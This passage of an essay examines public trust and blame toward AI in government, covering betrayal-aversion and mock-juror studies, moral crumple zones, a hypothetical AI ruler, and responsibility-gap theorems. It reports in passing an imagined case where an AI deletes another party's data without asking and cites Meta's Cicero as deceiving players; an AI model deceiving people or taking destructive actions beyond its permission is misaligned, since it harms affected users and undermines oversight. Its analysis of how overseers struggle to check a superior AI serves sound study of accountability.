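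Bohnet and Zeckhauser explain the gap by a betrayal cost. Getting $8 because someone took advantage of you is worse than getting $8 because of a marble. If betrayal feels like losing a further b dollars, and the player is otherwise indifferent to risk, his threshold becomes (2 + b)/(7 + b). A threshold of 0.54 then implies a b of about $3.90, nearly twice the $2 he loses by getting $8 instead of $10. This figure is rough because it treats an average as one person's answer, but it suggests the betrayal cost is not trivial. In 2008 Bohnet, Greig and colleagues reported generally higher thresholds for human partners in six countries, including Brazil, China and Oman.

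The students may instead have disliked giving up control or having to judge a stranger's character. Bohnet and Zeckhauser accept that the students' thresholds cannot separate these motives from a dislike of betrayal. They point to other experiments in which employers paid to punish workers who had accepted a high wage and then shirked, which makes sense if the employers felt betrayed. That is good evidence that people resent betrayal, but they may also dislike losing control. The difference between the two motives matters for AI, because someone who hands a decision to a machine gives up control of it even if the machine cannot betray anyone.

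The game also let players who feared betrayal by a stranger keep a sure $10 instead. Claimants rarely have a safe alternative like this. Sharna Vincent could not have avoided HMRC's data match by claiming Child Benefit elsewhere.

### Machines that seem like agents

Vanneste and Puranam, in *Artificial Intelligence, Trust, and Perceptions of Agency*, argue that betrayal aversion could extend to AI. People tend to see modern AI as less of an agent than a human but more of one than other technology. If they see more agency in an AI, they should think it more capable and therefore trust it more. But they should also expect to feel more betrayed if it fails them, which would make them trust it less. Making a system seem more like a person may therefore raise or lower trust, depending on which effect is stronger.

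Perceived agency should also shift attention from the designer to the machine. *Could More Human-Like AI Undermine Trust?*, INSEAD Knowledge's summary of the research, says, "The more animated the puppet, the less noticeable its strings are." If this is right, Albania's government took a risk when it gave Diella a face, a costume and a script about loyalty. Albanians might trust the system more at first, feel worse if it failed them, and be slower to look for the people behind it.

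These are predictions, since the article is theoretical and reports no experiment. Killoran, Park and Kietzmann's critique raised concerns about AI's opacity, its capacity for betrayal and the harm it might do. In their reply, *Trust and Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Vanneste and Puranam distinguish opacity from explainability and cite Cicero, a program Meta built to play the board game Diplomacy, as a system with a demonstrated ability to deceive. Their prediction may not depend on this example, since it requires only that people expect betrayal from AI, whether or not AI is capable of it.

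In *Rage Against the Machine or Humans?*, Delle Foglie, Papa and Spagnolo had participants play a trust game with either a person or a machine that reproduced the probabilities of human choices. Participants trusted the person less, even after the researchers allowed for what they believed about other people's behaviour and how they felt about unknown odds. A dislike of losing control does not easily explain this, because the player gives up control in both cases. But the machine was closer to Bohnet and Zeckhauser's bowl of marbles than to a modern AI system, so the result provides little evidence about how people respond to a machine that appears to act for reasons.

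Such a machine is hard to test with the trust game, which works because $22 tempts the second player. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) point out in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* that an AI system is unlikely to value money as people do. They also describe a study in which people found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". Mark Ryan, who thinks people can rely on AI but not trust it, could answer that ordinary speech is often confused. He may be right, but the confusion would still be common enough for a government to take into account.

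People may even hold a system to promises that others made. *When Talk and Walk Diverge* (Ghasemaghaei, 2026) reports that people lose trust in an AI's integrity when its recommendations depart from its organisation's stated policy. On Hawley's account of trust, it was the organisation that made and broke the commitment.

### Where blame for an AI goes

The most detailed recent evidence on blame comes from Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), whose first author is not the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen. They asked 199 American graduates to act as jurors in imaginary lawsuits over harm involving generative AI. Each juror judged two of four cases, and in every case the victim had lost $100,000.

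In one case, a restaurant owner shares a web server with the owner of an online electronics shop, who manages it badly and ignores advice to back up the files. The restaurant owner asks an AI system to fix his slow website without mentioning that some of the data belongs to the shop owner. The AI finds the server full and deletes the shop's records without asking anyone. Jurors divided the fault among the shop owner (the victim), the restaurant owner (the user), the company that built and ran the AI (the deployer) and the AI.

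Thirty-six per cent of the jurors gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. One juror gave it 65 per cent of the fault for the deleted files because it had not checked with anyone first. Another gave it 35 per cent but added that it could only delete what the deployer's settings allowed. Jurors blamed the AI much more often in the two cases where the deployer's product had clearly helped cause the harm (37 and 40 per cent of the verdicts) than in the two where it had not (10 and 16 per cent).

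The researchers then told the jurors that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. Three jurors who had started with identical verdicts on a leaked manuscript handled the 15 per cent of fault they had assigned to the AI quite differently.

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three jurors at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
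| First juror afterwards | 10% | 55% | 35% | excluded |
| Second juror afterwards | 12% | 47% | 41% | excluded |
| Third juror afterwards | 25% | 30% | 45% | excluded |

The first juror moved all of the AI's fault to the company that deployed it. The second scaled up everyone else's share in proportion. The third reduced the company's share and assigned more fault to the two people. Under a rule that deducts the victim's share of fault from the damages, the manuscript's author could have recovered $90,000 from the first juror's verdict but only $75,000 from the third's.

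Nguyen and colleagues call this blame leakage and measure it in two ways. If the deployer should absorb all of the AI's fault, blame leaked to the victim or the user in 73 per cent of the verdicts that had blamed the AI. If scaling up the other parties' shares in proportion is acceptable, it leaked in 27 per cent. The lower figure is better evidence that removing the AI changed how jurors saw the other parties, because the higher one also counts people like the second juror, who only rescaled the shares. The higher figure still matters to victims, who lose money either way.

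Learning the legal consequences hardly changed the jurors' verdicts. In the last stage, the researchers explained rules under which one percentage point could decide whether a victim got anything, and a calculator showed the effect of each verdict. Only 10 of 258 verdicts crossed the threshold, compared with 3 of 131 among jurors who had learned only about rules without thresholds. One juror lowered a victim's share of the blame from 50 to 49 per cent, just enough to preserve his compensation, and called it "a small adjustment". None of the jurors who crossed a threshold mentioned the money when they gave their reasons.

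Jurors who saw everyday AI systems as having minds blamed the AI only slightly more, if at all. Blame had a correlation of 0.12 with the belief that AI can plan and control itself, and 0.11 with the belief that it can feel pain and pleasure, and neither was clearly different from zero. This counts slightly against the view that people blame a machine more when they see it as having agency, but the questions were about AI that the jurors used themselves, not the systems in the lawsuits.

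All four lawsuits were private disputes, and the jurors decided without the discussion a real jury would have. If something similar happens when a ministry's system fails, some of the blame would fall on the user, who is the caseworker who followed the recommendation, or on the victim, such as a claimant who misread a form. Telling the public that software cannot be responsible would then not be enough to direct blame to the ministry.

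### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish named this danger after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator with limited control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system and its makers.

One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand with unreliable readings. They made serious mistakes, but automation had left pilots with less practice at manual flying, then returned control to them when flying manually was especially difficult. Blaming only the pilots leaves out the people who designed that arrangement.

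Elish drew on case histories, and experiments only partly support her idea. As Nguyen and colleagues note in their review, Awad and colleagues (2020) found that people blamed an automated car less when it and a human driver both made mistakes. Franklin and colleagues (2021) found that people blamed automated drivers more in the situations they tested. The mock jurors' judgments do not settle the matter, because the users in their cases had real choices and had made some bad ones, while an operator in a crumple zone has much less control.

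Public bodies often promise a "human in the loop", a person who reviews what the machine recommends. This can create a crumple zone, in which the reviewer takes the blame for the machine's errors. That could have happened in Michigan, where anyone who read only the names in Michelle Davison's file would blame the employees and not the logic trees. A reviewer protects claimants if she has the time, information and authority to disagree with the machine. If she has none of these, her approval mainly shields her superiors from blame.

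### Punishment without outrage

*The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2021), by Gabriel Lima and colleagues, reports two studies with more than 3,500 participants. People wanted to punish AI systems and robots that caused harm, yet they attributed hardly any mental states to the machines and did not expect the punishment to deter them or to achieve retribution. They were also unwilling to let machines own assets, which a machine would need to pay a fine.

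These answers are not strictly contradictory. Someone may say that a machine deserves punishment to protest what happened, which is one of the uses Altehenger and Menges find for blame. Participants may also have assumed that some punishment was appropriate because they were given a scale for punishing a robot. Either way, wanting to punish a machine is not evidence that it is a suitable target for punishment, and these participants seem to have partly agreed.

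People may want to punish a machine and still be less angry with it than they would be with a person. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* (2023), Yochanan Bigman and colleagues report eight studies about employers that discriminated against women in hiring. Participants felt less outrage when an algorithm rather than a person had made the decisions, mainly because they thought the algorithm was less likely to be prejudiced. They also considered the company less legally liable.

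The first reaction is reasonable, since a hiring algorithm does not despise women. The second is a mistake, or at least needs a separate argument. The company chose the algorithm, could have tested it, and benefited from its speed, and the women it rejected lost the same jobs they would have lost to a prejudiced recruiter. The Dutch tax administration's risk model was not hostile to foreigners either, but people chose nationality as one of its inputs.

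Lima's and Bigman's participants judged machines before most people had talked to a fluent chatbot. Current systems can apologise, give reasons and argue back. People might attribute more motives to these systems and feel more outrage, or they might feel less because they are so used to them. The older results are weak evidence about either possibility.

### Hiding behind an algorithm

If people are less outraged when a machine decides, a minister has a reason to let machines make unpopular decisions. Till Feier, Jan Gogoll and Matthias Uhl tested a simple version of this situation in a laboratory experiment, reported in *Hiding Behind Machines* (2022). People who delegated a decision that harmed others avoided punishment more easily when they delegated it to a machine than to a person.

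Adam Ozer, Philip Waggoner and Ryan Kennedy got a different result in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-Makers* (2024). In two survey experiments, they asked Americans about judges who received advice from an algorithm. They found no general sign that agreeing with the algorithm reduced blame for judges or that overruling it increased blame.

The two results are compatible because the judge in the surveys still made the decision himself, while the people in the laboratory had handed it over. Neither experiment involved a politician, whose supporters and opponents would start with strong views about whether he was to blame. But the results suggest that the public is less likely to blame an official who can say the machine decided than one who has to admit he agreed with it. That is a good reason to make someone sign for each rule an AI authority applies, provided that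 person can actually change it.

### Losing control

Blame aimed at the wrong target can still help investigators. Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, accept that AI cannot be responsible but propose treating complaints about it as clues to what went wrong. If people say they don't know how a system works, its designers may have explained it badly. If they say they could not change its decision, the institution may have given it too much authority. If they call the result unethical, the institution may have breached a shared standard. Killoran and Park have not shown that institutions would learn more this way, but the proposal is sensible. For example, Vincent's complaint that nobody was interested in her explanation described fairly exactly what was wrong with HMRC's process.

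The second kind of complaint may be common even where nothing has gone wrong. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, asked about 1,200 people in the United Kingdom to read short descriptions of how the state handles taxes, welfare benefits and bail. In some descriptions, human officials did the work. In others, AI did routine parts of it, with benefits such as greater efficiency. A third set included both these benefits and a warning that the state would come to depend on the AI, that people could not effectively challenge its decisions, or that nobody could see how it reached them.

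People who read only about the benefits of AI trusted the government more than those who read about human officials, with an average score of 3.71 against 3.21. But they also felt more strongly that they were losing control over government decisions, by 0.36 points from an average of 4.14 on a seven-point scale. Among those who read any of the warnings, this feeling averaged about 5.4, trust was lower than among those who read about human officials, and about two thirds wanted the state to use less AI.

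Wuttke and colleagues call the danger "failure by success". A government wins trust with faster services, uses that trust to extend the system, and loses it when people notice what they have given up. The experiment makes this plausible but does not show that it happens, because respondents spent minutes reacting to a few paragraphs, not years dealing with a real system. The comparison was also somewhat unfair to AI. The descriptions of human officials included no paragraph on how hard it can be to challenge an official or learn the reasons for a decision, as claimants in Robodebt found.

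The result for the favourable description does not have this weakness, because that description mentioned no dangers. Respondents who received it read only that AI would do routine work well. On average, they trusted the government more and felt less in control of it.

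## An AI government more competent than any human one

The people in Wuttke's survey read about AI that did routine work for officials. This section considers a country of ten million people governed by an AI system. The system writes the laws, sets the budget and directs the ministries. It makes better political decisions than any person or assembly could, but it sometimes makes grave errors. In its sixth year, it moves money from flood defences to hospitals and misjudges how one river will behave, and 300 people in a valley town drown. Nobody had deliberately biased the system or ignored a warning.

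No such government exists, and Albania's Diella is far from being one. The systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Michigan were easy to object to because they did their work badly. An objection to an AI government that outperformed every human one would need a basis other than poor performance.

### Knowing better and having the right to rule

The simplest argument for the system is that whoever makes the best decisions should rule. The philosopher David Estlund calls this the expert/boss fallacy. In an exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan on Cato Unbound, he allowed that an expert may be right about what the law should be, then asked, "what makes you boss?" The argument needs another principle, for example that whoever knows best may make laws and force others to obey them. Estlund finds this principle implausible. It would mean we could settle whether Catholics have a right to rule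 just by settling whether they are correct.

Estlund's own principle is that rulers need a justification that nobody can reasonably reject. He explains in *Why Not Epistocracy?* (2003) that an objection can count even if it is mistaken, provided it isn't crazy or vicious. We can ignore a man who objects that an arrangement does not make him king, or that it gives too much power to the fairies, but not someone who doubts that the pope is wise enough to rule, even if the pope is.

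Estlund used this principle against epistocracy, his name for rule by those who know best. John Stuart Mill had proposed extra votes for educated people. Estlund granted that education helps people rule wisely, but argued that the educated might also share some trait, such as racism, that cancels the benefit. Even if reformers chose a group of educated voters that matched the population in race, class and gender, it might still have a harmful trait that nobody had thought to check for.

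This demographic objection is weaker against an AI, which belongs to no social class and whose rule places no citizen above another. It still has some force, because the system's skill could have come with an unnoticed trait, and a citizen would not be crazy to suspect this. But few governments could be justified if suspicion alone were enough to rule them out. *Are There Demographic Objections to Democracy?* argues that the reasoning applies to democracy too.

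Aristotle thought that several people usually decide better than the wisest of them alone, but that someone so much wiser that the others had nothing to add ought to rule. The AI is, by stipulation, that much wiser, though Estlund's principle also requires that no one could reasonably doubt this. Elsewhere, Estlund accepts that a gap in competence sometimes permits interference, as with children, but only when the person is bad at the decisions in question. Someone can be good at governing even if a machine is better.

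### The objection from answerability

The families in the valley will want to know why their relatives died. Their complaint suggests an argument against the system that does not depend on how often it errs.

1. Authority over people must be answerable to them.
2. This system cannot answer to anyone.
3. So the people it governs may reasonably reject it.

The philosopher Seth Lazar's work supports Premise 1. MINT Research's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation, in Oxford Studies in Political Philosophy* summarises his view that people must be able to know about governing power and challenge it. Without that knowledge, the families could not find out whether the system had weighed their town's safety and taken a reasonable risk that turned out badly, or had made a mistake.

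Voters are an obvious counterexample to premise 1. *What Will You Tell Them When They Ask You?* (2026) points out that ordinary citizens in a democracy are formally unaccountable, as they were in classical Athens, and treats this as part of what makes popular rule possible. Nobody can summon a voter to explain her vote. But each voter has a tiny share of power and has to live under the result, whereas the AI has nearly all the power and doesn't live in the valley. Premise 1 is more plausible if it applies only to those who rule on other people's behalf.

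*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025) argues that opaque government is illegitimate only when the opacity leads to violations of the public's rights or of rulers' duties to the public. It also argues that algorithms seem not to have such duties in the relevant sense, so the usual standards of legitimacy would apply to them with less force. This may be true of the algorithm, but the people who installed the system or keep it running still owe the families an explanation. Otherwise a government could cancel its citizens' rights by replacing its ministers with software.

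Premise 2 is weaker than it looks. A very capable system might give the families its real reasons, show them the river model it used, consider their criticism and restore the spending, which is more than most ministers do. But the system has nothing to lose, and Schmitz and Bryson (2025) argue in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* that institutions hold people responsible by relying on their lasting aversion to losing status, liberty or safety. A developer can program a system to respond to penalties, but someone can delete that response just as easily. So the system may be answerable but not accountable in the sense that involves blame and sanction.

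The country could also make a person answer for the AI's errors, as Albania's decree tried to do by making Rama responsible for Diella. The public would probably approve. *When artificial intelligence meets accountability* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a survey experiment on AI in public decisions, found that people considered humans more legitimate than AI systems as the ones to hold accountable, and the officials who operate a system more legitimate than its developers.

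A minister could explain why she kept the AI in power and how she monitored it. But if the families asked why it cut that particular budget, she could only repeat what it had told her. *Unowned Reasons*, a thesis on generative AI and democratic judgement, calls this "answerability theater", in which people still sign decisions and follow procedures but nobody can defend the reasons. Rama could learn enough about hospital laundry to defend a contract, but no minister could learn enough to defend this budget if it really is beyond human ability.

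### Removing a ruler without blaming it

Even if nobody can fully answer for the system, rejecting it might be unreasonable. Voters often remove governments over recessions that those governments did not cause. The citizens could likewise vote every five years on whether to switch the system off, without having to decide whether it deserved blame.

Being able to vote the system out would give voters much of the control that answerability is supposed to provide, as long as a human government could take over. After 20 years of AI government, there might be no ministers or officials who knew how to run a budget. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, adds that the power to override such a system must belong to identifiable human institutions and must not require abilities they lack. A vote easily meets the first condition, but it meets the second only if voters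 can tell when to use it. Removing the system would also not give the families an explanation.

Another reply is that an authority that cannot betray people may be safer than one that can. The system has no relatives to favour and no career to protect. If people mind betrayal more than bad luck, as Bohnet and Zeckhauser's results suggest, they might find a mistake by the AI easier to bear than a minister's treachery. But the people who maintain the system could still betray the public by altering it. Even if they never did, the citizens might not be free, because an AI that cannot betray anyone can still have uncontrolled power to interfere with them. Rost cites Philip Pettit's view that people are dominated whenever someone has such power over them, however kindly it is used.

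The strongest reason to keep the system is that a human government would do worse. Jason Brennan, in *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, argues that citizens have a right to competent rule. He concedes that epistocracy seems to fail the test of being acceptable to all reasonable people, but considers it less unjust than giving everyone a vote. Suppose a human government would have lost 2,000 people over the same six years through worse hospitals and flood planning. Those people have families too, though nobody can know who they are. Those who reject the AI owe them an explanation of why answerability was worth that many lives.

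So the objection justifies rejecting an AI ruler that citizens cannot remove and that nobody answers for. It is weaker if citizens can remove the AI and ministers must defend keeping it, though the families would still have no person who could defend the decision itself.

### Donahue's objection

Sean Donahue (2025), in *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, argues that the most popular objections to epistocracy do not apply when the ruler is an AI that decides better than any human individual or group. He uses this result to look for a deeper fault in epistocracy. His Collective Moral Achievement Objection is that no form of epistocracy gives a people enough opportunity to build a record of meaningful moral achievement by acting together, rather than as individuals who happen to behave well.

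For example, a country's citizens might argue for 30 years about imprisoning debtors and finally vote to stop. Under the AI, the practice might have ended in the first week. Individuals could still be generous to debtors, but the citizens would not have changed their minds and ended the practice themselves.

No improvement in the system would remove this objection, whereas better explanations might weaken the objection from answerability. Its weakness is that debtors have a strong reason to prefer the first week. Self-government also gives a people a record of moral failure, and Australians can reasonably regard Robodebt as part of theirs. Donahue has identified something valuable that AI rule would take away, but it is hard to see why this should always outweigh the interests of people a worse government would harm. His argument is more persuasive as a reason to have the AI advise and the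 public decide, because the achievement can then still be the public's.

### A vote that leaves nobody responsible

People who object that nobody answers for an AI's decisions usually assume that human institutions do better. Pavel Naumov and Jia Tao, in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025), prove a theorem that makes this harder to assume. They consider decisions with two possible outcomes, Yes and No, which a group reaches in one or more steps. The group has perfect information if everyone knows what happened at the earlier steps. Their terms have exact meanings:

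- A person is **responsible** for an outcome if, at some step on the way to it, she had a strategy that guaranteed the opposite outcome whatever the others did.
- The **responsibility gap** is the set of final results for which no single person is responsible.
- A **dictator** at a given step is someone who can guarantee Yes from there and can also guarantee No.
- An **elected dictatorship** is a procedure in which every possible course of the decision passes through a step where somebody is a dictator. It need not be the same person each time.

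The theorem states that, with perfect information, a procedure has no responsibility gap if and only if it is an elected dictatorship.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cal decide whether to cut the flood budget. They vote at the same time, and the majority wins. Ana and Ben vote Yes, Cal votes No, and the cut passes. Under the definition, a person is responsible only if they had a strategy that would have prevented the result whatever the others did. Ana had no such strategy, because her No would have defeated the cut given how Ben and Cal actually voted, but not if both had voted Yes. The same is true of Ben, and Cal couldn't guarantee a No either, so nobody is responsible. This reasoning applies to all eight combinations of votes, including the unanimous ones, so every result falls into the gap.

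Voting aloud in turn helps a little. If Ana says Yes and Ben says No, Cal decides the result alone and is responsible for it. If Ana and Ben both say Yes, the cut passes and nobody is responsible, because a No from Ben would only have left the decision to Cal.

In one of Naumov and Tao's examples, a dean can decide a question herself or send it to a committee of three. The dean is a dictator at the first step, so she is responsible even for what the committee decides. Naumov and Tao remark that university administrators often delegate unpopular decisions this way.

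### Whether gaps still count against AI rule

An AI government that can guarantee either outcome of every decision passes this test, because it is always the dictator and leaves no responsibility gap. But the agent responsible under the theorem may be one that nobody can fittingly blame. Naumov and Tao distinguish the gap they study, which majority voting has, from the one Matthias described, in which the agent that acted is not a moral agent. AI rule has the gap Matthias described.

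So defenders of democracy can't complain merely that AI rule leaves no individual responsible, because an ordinary vote may do the same. They can still complain that AI rule leaves fewer people to question. Ana can explain her vote, and if she took a bribe, we can blame her for that. She and Cal together could have stopped the cut. Blame is difficult to divide among many people, but those people had reasons for what they did. Under AI rule, we can question only those who installed the AI or kept it in power.

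The theorem leaves out most of what people ordinarily consider when they blame someone, such as intention, carelessness and how much each person contributed. Its definition of responsibility rests on the principle that people are responsible only if they could have done otherwise, which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt set out and rejected in 1969. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) discusses American states where a condemned prisoner is spared only if a clemency board and then the governor support it. If the board refuses and an innocent prisoner dies, neither the board nor the governor is responsible under this definition, because neither could have guaranteed a reprieve, though most people would blame a board that had ignored the evidence.

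The theorem also fails if there is a third option. Someone who can rule out any one of three outcomes, but cannot guarantee any of them, is always responsible without being a dictator.

Jiang and Naumov's *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) offers a partial remedy. It calls someone second-order responsible if she could have guaranteed that somebody would be responsible for any bad outcome. When Ana and Ben both say Yes aloud and the cut is a mistake, both are second-order responsible, because if either had said No, someone would have been responsible for any later Yes. Jiang and Naumov prove that if *n* people each act once, in a fixed sequence and knowing the earlier choices, somebody is always responsible at the *n*th order or lower. By similar reasoning, the founders of an AI government could be responsible for leaving nobody responsible, if they could have kept a human in a position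 to decide.

A human veto would only partly achieve this. Suppose the AI proposes measures and a president accepts or rejects them. Once the AI has proposed a cut, she can guarantee either outcome, so she is responsible for her choice. But if the AI never proposes a flood barrier that the valley needs, she cannot guarantee one, and neither can the AI, since she might have rejected it, so nobody is responsible for the missing barrier. For someone to be responsible, she would also need the power to order a barrier herself.

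She would also have to know that the valley needed one. Naumov and Tao illustrate this with a game in which Alice holds a long straw and a short one, and Bob picks one without knowing which is which. Picking the other straw would have changed the result, but it seems wrong to hold Bob responsible for not picking it. They therefore count someone with imperfect information as responsible only if she had a strategy for preventing the outcome and knew what it was.

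Gap-free procedures and dictatorships then no longer match exactly. A procedure still has no gap if every course of the decision includes someone who knows how to guarantee Yes and how to guarantee No, but some procedures without such a person also have no gap. Every gap-free procedure must include, on every course, someone who knows how to guarantee one outcome and can guarantee the other, perhaps without knowing how. Meeting this condition does not always prevent a gap.

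### Telling an error from a puzzling success

If the outcomes that matter are "the valley floods" and "the valley stays dry", the president is in Bob's position. She can accept the cut or reject it, but she doesn't know which choice keeps people alive. A decision that looks wrong to her may be an error, or it may be sound for reasons she cannot follow. The second case will probably be more common with a better system, because part of its advantage is detecting what people miss.

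A president would find it difficult to decide when to overrule such an AI, even with good advisers. Suppose it makes 1,000 important decisions a year and ten are grave errors. Her advisers object to eight of the ten, but also to a fifth of the 990 sound decisions, which is 198. Only 8 of their 206 objections, or about 4 per cent, are correct. If she reverses all 206 decisions, she prevents eight grave errors but loses 198 sound decisions. If the AI improves until it makes one grave error a year, and her advisers stay as good as they were, only about one objection in 250 is correct. She will probably stop listening to them, and will then miss the error.

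Rost argues that theories of government have always assumed a rough "cognitive comparability" between rulers and ruled. A parliament can give power to a central bank because it can follow what the bank does, judge the results and take the power back. But a vastly superior AI would understand its overseers much better than they understood it. Rost assesses such a system on six dimensions and finds structural failures on four. Better institutions might fix two of these, by limiting what the system may decide and by keeping the state able to cope if it fails. Citizens also could not follow the system's reasons or control it well enough to escape domination, and Rost thinks these two failures require new political theory. Separate checks would also begin to fail together, because a court that might normally catch what parliament misses would miss the same errors for the same reason.

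People may be able to judge an AI government by its results without following its reasoning, as patients do with surgeons. Rost discusses a similar theory by Joseph Raz, that an authority is legitimate if obeying it helps people do what they already have reason to do. Citizens would then need only the system's track record. This could work for hospital waiting times, which they can measure every month, but it would not work well for rare disasters. If human governments cause one catastrophe every 20 years and the AI causes one every 40, there would be about five in a century under humans and two or three under the AI, a difference that could easily be luck. We stipulated that the AI was better, but its citizens might not get good evidence in their lifetimes that it causes fewer catastrophes, which is what matters most to them.

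Overseers can still catch errors that break a rule they understand. Basic arithmetic was enough to find Robodebt's false debts. The country could forbid the AI to cut flood spending below a fixed level without a public vote, and any breach would be obvious. Somebody would have to think of such rules in advance, and they would block some good decisions, but they would not require the president to outthink the system.

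### A framework for bureaucracies

Schmitz and Bryson propose a way to use AI in government that keeps responsibility with people. They want to avoid what they call ethics sinks, arrangements in which responsibility disappears because people wrongly treat something as a moral agent. They blame ethics sinks on choices about design and purchasing, which governments could make differently. Their framework has three rules:

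1. Keep clear and just lines of human accountability for every decision that involves AI.
2. Make sure that people can verify that the system's outputs are correct and appropriate.
3. Use AI only where it does not hinder a bureaucracy's two purposes, which are carrying out the legislature's decisions faithfully and keeping the state stable over the long term.

They compare AI to a government's muscles and ligaments, which make it stronger without choosing its direction. Officials would not have to understand how a system works. For instance, if an AI marks where two documents disagree, an official can read both and see whether it is right. This is sensible for most of what ministries do. HMRC would have broken the second rule when it moved its payroll check to the end of the process.

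An AI government would break that rule much more thoroughly. Schmitz and Bryson believe people will always be able to evaluate a system's work as long as humans can read the laws going in and the results coming out. But the president can read every line of the flood budget and still be unable to tell whether it is a mistake. By their own standard, nobody can legitimately blame her for an output she could not verify. The first rule then fails too, because a minister who must answer for the budget anyway becomes a moral crumple zone.

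The third rule raises a problem even if the system is usually right. Schmitz and Bryson argue that a state is stable partly because its officials have different moral outlooks, so some will question an instruction or expose a wrong. Sandra Palmen's superiors in the Dutch tax administration ignored her memo, but a government run by a single system might have no one who would write one.

Schmitz and Bryson's framework would forbid AI rule if applied strictly, and they never meant it to make such rule acceptable. The country could keep the system as an adviser and let it act only where officials can check the result. Officials could then answer for what the system did, but it would no longer act alone on decisions that people cannot check, where its advantage over them may be greatest.
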